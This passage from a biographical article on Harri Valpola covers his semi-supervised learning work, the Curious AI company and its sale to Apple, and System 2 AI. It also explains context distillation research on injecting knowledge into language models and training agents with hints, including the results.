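By 2020, surveys of the field routinely included Mean Teacher. *An Overview of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2020) presents it as a remedy for confirmation bias, though newer methods had already surpassed its results. FixMatch, which Google researchers published that year, has no separate teacher. A single network labels a slightly altered image. If the network is confident in the label, it learns to give the same answer for a heavily distorted version. With 250 labels, FixMatch had an error rate of 5.07 per cent on CIFAR-10, lower than Mean Teacher's best result with 4,000.

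The running average of weights lasted longer and spread to methods that use no labels. BYOL (2020), from DeepMind, and DINO (2021), from Facebook, both train a student network to match a teacher whose weights are a running average of the student's. Paper Digest's *Most Influential NEURIPS 2017 Paper* (2026) ranks Mean Teacher 13th among the 2017 papers at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Far fewer researchers used the ladder network's decoder, since the simpler methods worked on harder images without one.

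### Separating objects and planning actions

Curious AI also returned to problems from Valpola's work on the cortex. Tagger (2016), which he developed with Klaus Greff, Jürgen Schmidhuber and colleagues at the company, learns to divide a scene into objects without labels. It assigns each part of the input to one of several groups, denoises each group with a ladder network, uses the result to improve the assignment, and repeats this over several rounds. It classified cluttered images of textured digits better than convolutional networks, the usual choice for images, although its own layers had no built-in information about how pixels are arranged. With few labels, it also clearly outperformed a plain ladder network.

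Later work used denoising to plan actions. A program can learn a model of its surroundings and then search for the actions the model predicts will work best. But the search tends to find plans that look excellent only because the model is wrong about unfamiliar situations. In *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders* (2019), Rinu Boney, Valpola and colleagues trained a denoising autoencoder on the same experience as the model. The autoencoder leaves familiar sequences of events almost unchanged and alters unfamiliar ones a lot, so the size of the change can serve as a penalty on implausible plans. The penalty improved planning in simulated movement tasks and a simulated industrial process.

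### From research to products

In 2018 Valpola publicly argued for a "third wave" of AI. In ThisisFINLAND's *Finland is making the most of artificial intelligence*, he described the first wave as hand-written rules, the second as supervised learning, and the third as autonomous AI, which he said was emerging in research laboratories but not yet in products. According to The SHIFT, an event where he spoke that year, he compared existing systems to the fast, automatic thinking that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls System 1, and said they mostly lacked the slow, deliberate thinking of System 2.

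Valpola wanted to build a "digital coworker" for office and industrial work. Two pilot projects were under way by May 2018, according to Science|Business' *Imagining the future of artificial intelligence* (2018). One was to build software that could interpret the contents of documents. The other was to help operators run industrial processes such as chemical plants, where hundreds of components produce thousands of measurements a day. He said plants change so much that 20 years of records would be of limited use, so the system would have to learn from little data. He also argued that general AI would come from "a long succession of increasingly complex systems" in commercial use rather than from a research lab.

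The document project may have become the company's main business. Owler's business database entry, *The Curious AI Company*, describes the company as a provider of invoice automation and document analysis. That fits the pilot and Valpola's talk, in which he spoke of reducing data entry, but the entry names no customers and does not show how widely the product was used.

Apple later bought the company. *Curious AI*, a page by the investor DCVC, confirms the sale but gives no date or price. It describes the company's field as computer vision for robots and other problems in autonomy, and does not mention documents. AppleInsider's *Acquisitions* dates the purchase to January 2021 and lists the price as unknown. It also says Apple spent $33 million on all its acquisitions in the 2021 financial year, so if the date is right, Curious AI probably cost less than that. Valpola then worked at Apple,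 and he discusses that period in an episode of Aalto University's *Podcast about artificial intelligence*.

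## Apple and System 2 AI, since 2021

Valpola was a machine-learning scientist at Apple, according to System 2 AI, the company he founded next. Public profiles do not mention his team or projects there, and it is unclear whether Apple used Curious AI's methods in any product.

It is also uncertain how long he stayed at Apple. FOV Ventures, a venture capital firm that invested in System 2 AI, says he spent three years there after the sale of Curious AI. The sale reportedly took place in January 2021, so he would have left in early 2024, but Valpola dates System 2 AI to 2023. The simplest explanation is that he left in late 2023 and the investor rounded up. He may also have set up the new company before leaving, or the sale may have happened earlier than reported.

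### System 2 AI

Valpola founded System 2 AI with Alexander Ilin and Mathias Berglund and is its chief scientist. Ilin, his co-author since his Bayesian research, had been a professor at Aalto and a machine-learning scientist at Curious AI and Amazon. Berglund, like Valpola, had gone to Apple, and System 2 AI describes Berglund as a co-founder of Curious AI. The company's name recalls Valpola's remark in 2018 that existing AI mostly lacked System 2 thinking.

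System 2 AI wants to build systems that keep learning while they work. Most AI systems are trained once and then rarely improve with experience. The main difficulty is catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses old skills as it learns new ones. The company also wants its systems to choose which experiences to learn from. It describes itself as a small team that works with several research groups at Aalto and runs experiments on LUMI, a European supercomputer in Finland.

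FOV Ventures led a funding round with Westcott Investment Group and private investors, but its announcement does not give the amount. Westcott Investment Group is apparently connected to Court Westcott, the former chairman of Curious AI. The announcement is undated, but it cites results from a 2025 paper, so it probably appeared that year or later.

FOV Ventures, which has a stake in the company's success, calls the investment a "No Brainer" in its announcement. It describes the product as "digital co-workers" and places it in a "Third Wave" of AI. Valpola used both phrases at Curious AI in 2018, so his commercial goal seems to have changed little. The firm also writes that the company's agents will share what they learn, so that each installation improves all the others. Valpola's two papers from this period do not test that idea.

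### How context distillation works

Both papers are about adding new knowledge to a large language model. Such a model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, by giving every possible next token a probability. One way to add knowledge is to put it in the prompt, the text the model receives. This works immediately, but the model must process the same text again with every request. The other way is to change the model's weights by training. Context distillation trains the model to respond as it would with a particular text in the prompt, so that the text is no longer needed.

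The same model acts as both teacher and student. Kujanpää, Marttinen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation*, call the method prompt distillation and apply it to documents as follows:

1. The model generates questions about a document, and then answers to them.
2. The teacher receives the document, the question and the answer. The student receives only the question and the answer.
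3. At each position in the answer, both calculate the probabilities of every possible next token.
4. Training adjusts the student to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

If c is the document and hᵢ is the question plus the part of the answer before position i, the quantity to minimise is

L = (1/N) Σᵢ Σᵥ p(v | c, hᵢ) ln [ p(v | c, hᵢ) / p′(v | hᵢ) ]

where p is the teacher's probability for token v, p′ is the student's, and N is the number of tokens in the answer. This is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Valpola had also used in his thesis. The student consists of the original model and an adapter, a set of additional weights that start with no effect. Training changes only the adapter, and switching it off turns the student back into the teacher.

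Suppose a document reports that a company has moved its office from Espoo to Turku, and the question is where the office is. When the answer reaches the name of the city, the probabilities might be:

| | Turku | Espoo | Oulu | Divergence from teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, with the document | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | – |
| Student before training | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1.76 |
| Student after training | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

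Ordinary fine-tuning would treat one written answer as correct and push the probability of each of its words towards 1, which also changes behaviour unrelated to the document. If teacher and student both begin an answer with "The" 70 per cent of the time and "It" 30 per cent, the divergence is zero and distillation doesn't change the student. Fine-tuning on an answer that begins with "It" would still make "It" more likely. Kujanpää and colleagues argue that these unnecessary changes waste training data and make the model forget more.

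Distillation also works when some of the generated answers are wrong. If an answer wrongly puts the office in Espoo, the teacher still gives Turku a higher probability, and the student learns from those probabilities. The model can therefore generate varied answers without much harm from the occasional bad one.

Another setting, the temperature, flattens both sets of probabilities before the comparison. The main experiments use a temperature of 2, which changes the teacher's probabilities in the example to 0.68, 0.16 and 0.16. This gives the less likely cities more weight, so the student learns more about which answers to avoid.

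Other researchers had used context distillation to teach models a style, a persona or detailed instructions. Kujanpää and colleagues applied it to facts in ordinary documents, without using a larger model as the teacher. They cite Mean Teacher, where the teacher model used averaged weights rather than extra text, as an earlier example of self-distillation.

### Comparison with fine-tuning and retrieval

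Kujanpää and colleagues tested the method on Wikipedia, *New York Times* articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews, with about 200 documents and 1,000 test questions from each source. For every test question, the model generated 30 training questions from the documents, without access to the test question. The main alternative was retrieval, which searches the documents for each question and adds the most relevant ones to the prompt. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from Llama-3-8B, a fairly small open model from Meta.

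| Method | Amazon | Wikipedia | *New York Times* | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 75.9 | 89.5 | 87.5 | 69.8 |
| Prompt distillation | 86.1 | 94.4 | 93.6 | 79.5 |
| Retrieval | 86.3 | 95.6 | 96.3 | 78.6 |
| Prompt distillation and retrieval | 88.5 | 96.7 | 96.9 | 77.8 |

Without training or documents, the model answered between 21 and 61 per cent of the questions correctly, depending on the source. Distillation beat fine-tuning, which needed about ten times as many training questions to match it. Distillation did about as well as retrieval on two sources and slightly worse on the other two. A larger version, with 200 training questions per test question, did better than retrieval on every source except the *New York Times*.

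Retrieval remained better than distillation when a question required facts from several documents. On HotpotQA, a set of such questions, fine-tuning reached 68.9 per cent at best, distillation 73.7, retrieval 79.5, and distillation combined with retrieval 82.1. Each training question had covered only one paragraph, so the student model had no practice in combining facts.

Retrieval is also easier to keep up to date, since a new document only has to go into the database. Training the student took 24 hours on one graphics processor for about 200 documents. Distillation makes more sense when the documents change slowly and people ask about them often.

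When the larger Llama-3-70B generated the answers and acted as teacher, accuracy fell on three of the four sources. Kujanpää and colleagues think the student then learns to imitate the larger model's style instead of learning the facts.

The student model lost some of its earlier abilities. Its average score on six subjects of MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, fell from 38.3 to 34.0 per cent, compared with 31.9 after ordinary fine-tuning. Mixing in unrelated requests, on which the student had to keep its original behaviour, raised the score to 37.2. The larger version, trained with the same mix, reached 37.9.

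### Coaching an agent with hints

The second paper applies the method to agents, programs in which a language model uses tools to carry out a task in several steps. Developers usually improve an agent by adding instructions to its prompt, which grows longer with each new kind of task. In *Memento No More*, Alakuijala, Gao and colleagues (2025) compare this to relying on written notes when one cannot form new memories, as the main character does in the film *Memento*. Ilin and Valpola are the last two authors, and the first two are from Aalto.

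The agent uses Llama-3.1-70B. At each step it writes its reasoning and a piece of Python code, runs the code and receives the result. Training has three rounds.

In the first round, people write hints that describe the tools and good ways to solve each type of task. The teacher has the hints in its prompt, and the student learns to act the same way from the task description and the steps so far. The student still receives each section of the hints a tenth of the time, so that it does not learn to ignore its prompt.

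In the second round, the trained student attempts the training tasks without hints, and people look for recurring mistakes, such as forgetting to print a value it needed to inspect or failing to remove duplicates. For each type of mistake, people write a description and a corrective hint. Another language model uses the descriptions to find the steps where the mistakes occurred, and the program inserts the hint only at those steps. With the hint in its prompt, the agent produces better actions, which the student learns to produce without the hint. The third round repeats this with the mistakes that remain.

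The corrections therefore cover situations the student gets into, which an expert's flawless demonstrations might never include. People also don't have to solve any tasks themselves. Over the last two rounds, they had to give only 32 corrective hints for one set of tasks and 24 for the other.

The first set, ToolQA, has questions about data such as flights, coffee prices and Airbnb listings. OfficeBench has office tasks involving email, calendars, documents and spreadsheets. The table gives the percentage of test tasks completed.

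| Agent | ToolQA | OfficeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained Llama, documentation of the relevant tools only | 66.1 | 17.2 |
| Untrained Llama, full guidance for the task at hand | 96.9 | 89.1 |
| Untrained Llama, guidance for all tasks in one prompt | 88.4 | 81.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3, guidance for all tasks | 87.5 | 86.9 |
| GPT-4o, guidance for all tasks | 92.8 | 89.9 |
| Trained Llama after round 1, no guidance | 91.8 | 82.8 |
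| Trained Llama after round 2, no guidance | 95.7 | 87.3 |
| Trained Llama after round 3, no guidance | 97.9 | 90.3 |

The untrained model could already do most of the tasks if someone chose the right instructions for it. Its success rate fell by about eight points when the prompt contained the instructions for every kind of task. Training more than made up for this loss, and after three rounds the student did slightly better than its original teacher had with tailored instructions. It needed only 7 to 10 per cent as much input text as the other agents. Alakuijala and colleagues estimate that the shorter input saves enough computation to offset the training after fewer than 300 tasks.

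The trained agent clearly beat GPT-4o on ToolQA, but its lead on OfficeBench was only 0.4 points. That is less than one task, because OfficeBench had fewer than a hundred, and GPT-4o had only one attempt at each. Most of the ToolQA test questions followed templates that had appeared in training. With new templates, the agent finished just behind GPT-4o, which scored 87.1 per cent. Much stronger models have since superseded both GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. The comparison with the untrained Llama is a better test of the method, because the underlying model is the same.

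The experiments leave a lot open for a company that wants AI to keep learning at work. Alakuijala and colleagues trained a separate agent for each set of tasks and did not try to teach the ToolQA agent office work afterwards. The trained models showed no decline on standard tests of programming and mathematics, which is encouraging but does not show that an agent can learn one job after another. The agents also relied on the researchers to diagnose their mistakes, and instructions stored in a model's weights are harder to check than instructions in a prompt.

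### Later work on the method

By 2026, context distillation had become an active research field. Many newer versions are "on-policy", which means the student generates the training answers and the teacher supplies the probabilities, so the student trains on the kind of text it will produce, including its own errors.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Returns*, found an unexpected weakness in this approach. They trained a student to work without a text, then put the text back into its prompt. Accuracy fell in 8 of 14 combinations of model and task, and the student often got questions wrong that it had answered correctly without the text. Training had covered only the student's behaviour without it. In 12 of the 14 cases, adding a penalty for differences between the student's outputs with and without the text reduced the share of correct answers that became wrong when the text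 returned. The average reduction across all 14 cases was 7.2 percentage points.

The results of Kujanpää and colleagues show little of this problem, since retrieved documents improved the distilled model on three of the four sources. On Reddit its accuracy fell from 79.5 to 77.8 per cent, but that may be because many posts are similar and retrieval often finds the wrong one. Occasionally leaving hints in the student's prompt, as Alakuijala and colleagues did, might also help prevent the problem.

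An agent can also keep what it has learned without training it into the weights. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists two other ways. The agent can store memories, skills and tools outside the model, or developers can build the knowledge into the software that controls its steps. An instruction stored outside the model is easier to inspect and correct, but the agent has to find it at the right moment.

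### The podcast interview

Valpola was the guest on the first episode of *Ja ihminen loi älyn* ("And humankind created intelligence"), a podcast in which researchers Arno Solin and Eric Malmi interview people in Finnish AI. According to Aalto University's *New podcast explores Finnish contributions to artificial intelligence*, he said that artificial general intelligence is already here. The term usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks, but definitions differ widely. He also talked about the difficulties of robotics and how to share the benefits of AI evenly.

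The episode most likely came out in the second half of 2026. The cover image on Aalto University's *Ja ihminen loi älyn* page dates from July of that year, and the university updated the page on 9 October. Its summaries of the interview, which is in Finnish, do not give his reasons or his definition of general intelligence. System 2 AI's description of its work suggests that he still considers continual learning an unsolved problem. If so, his definition presumably does not require it.
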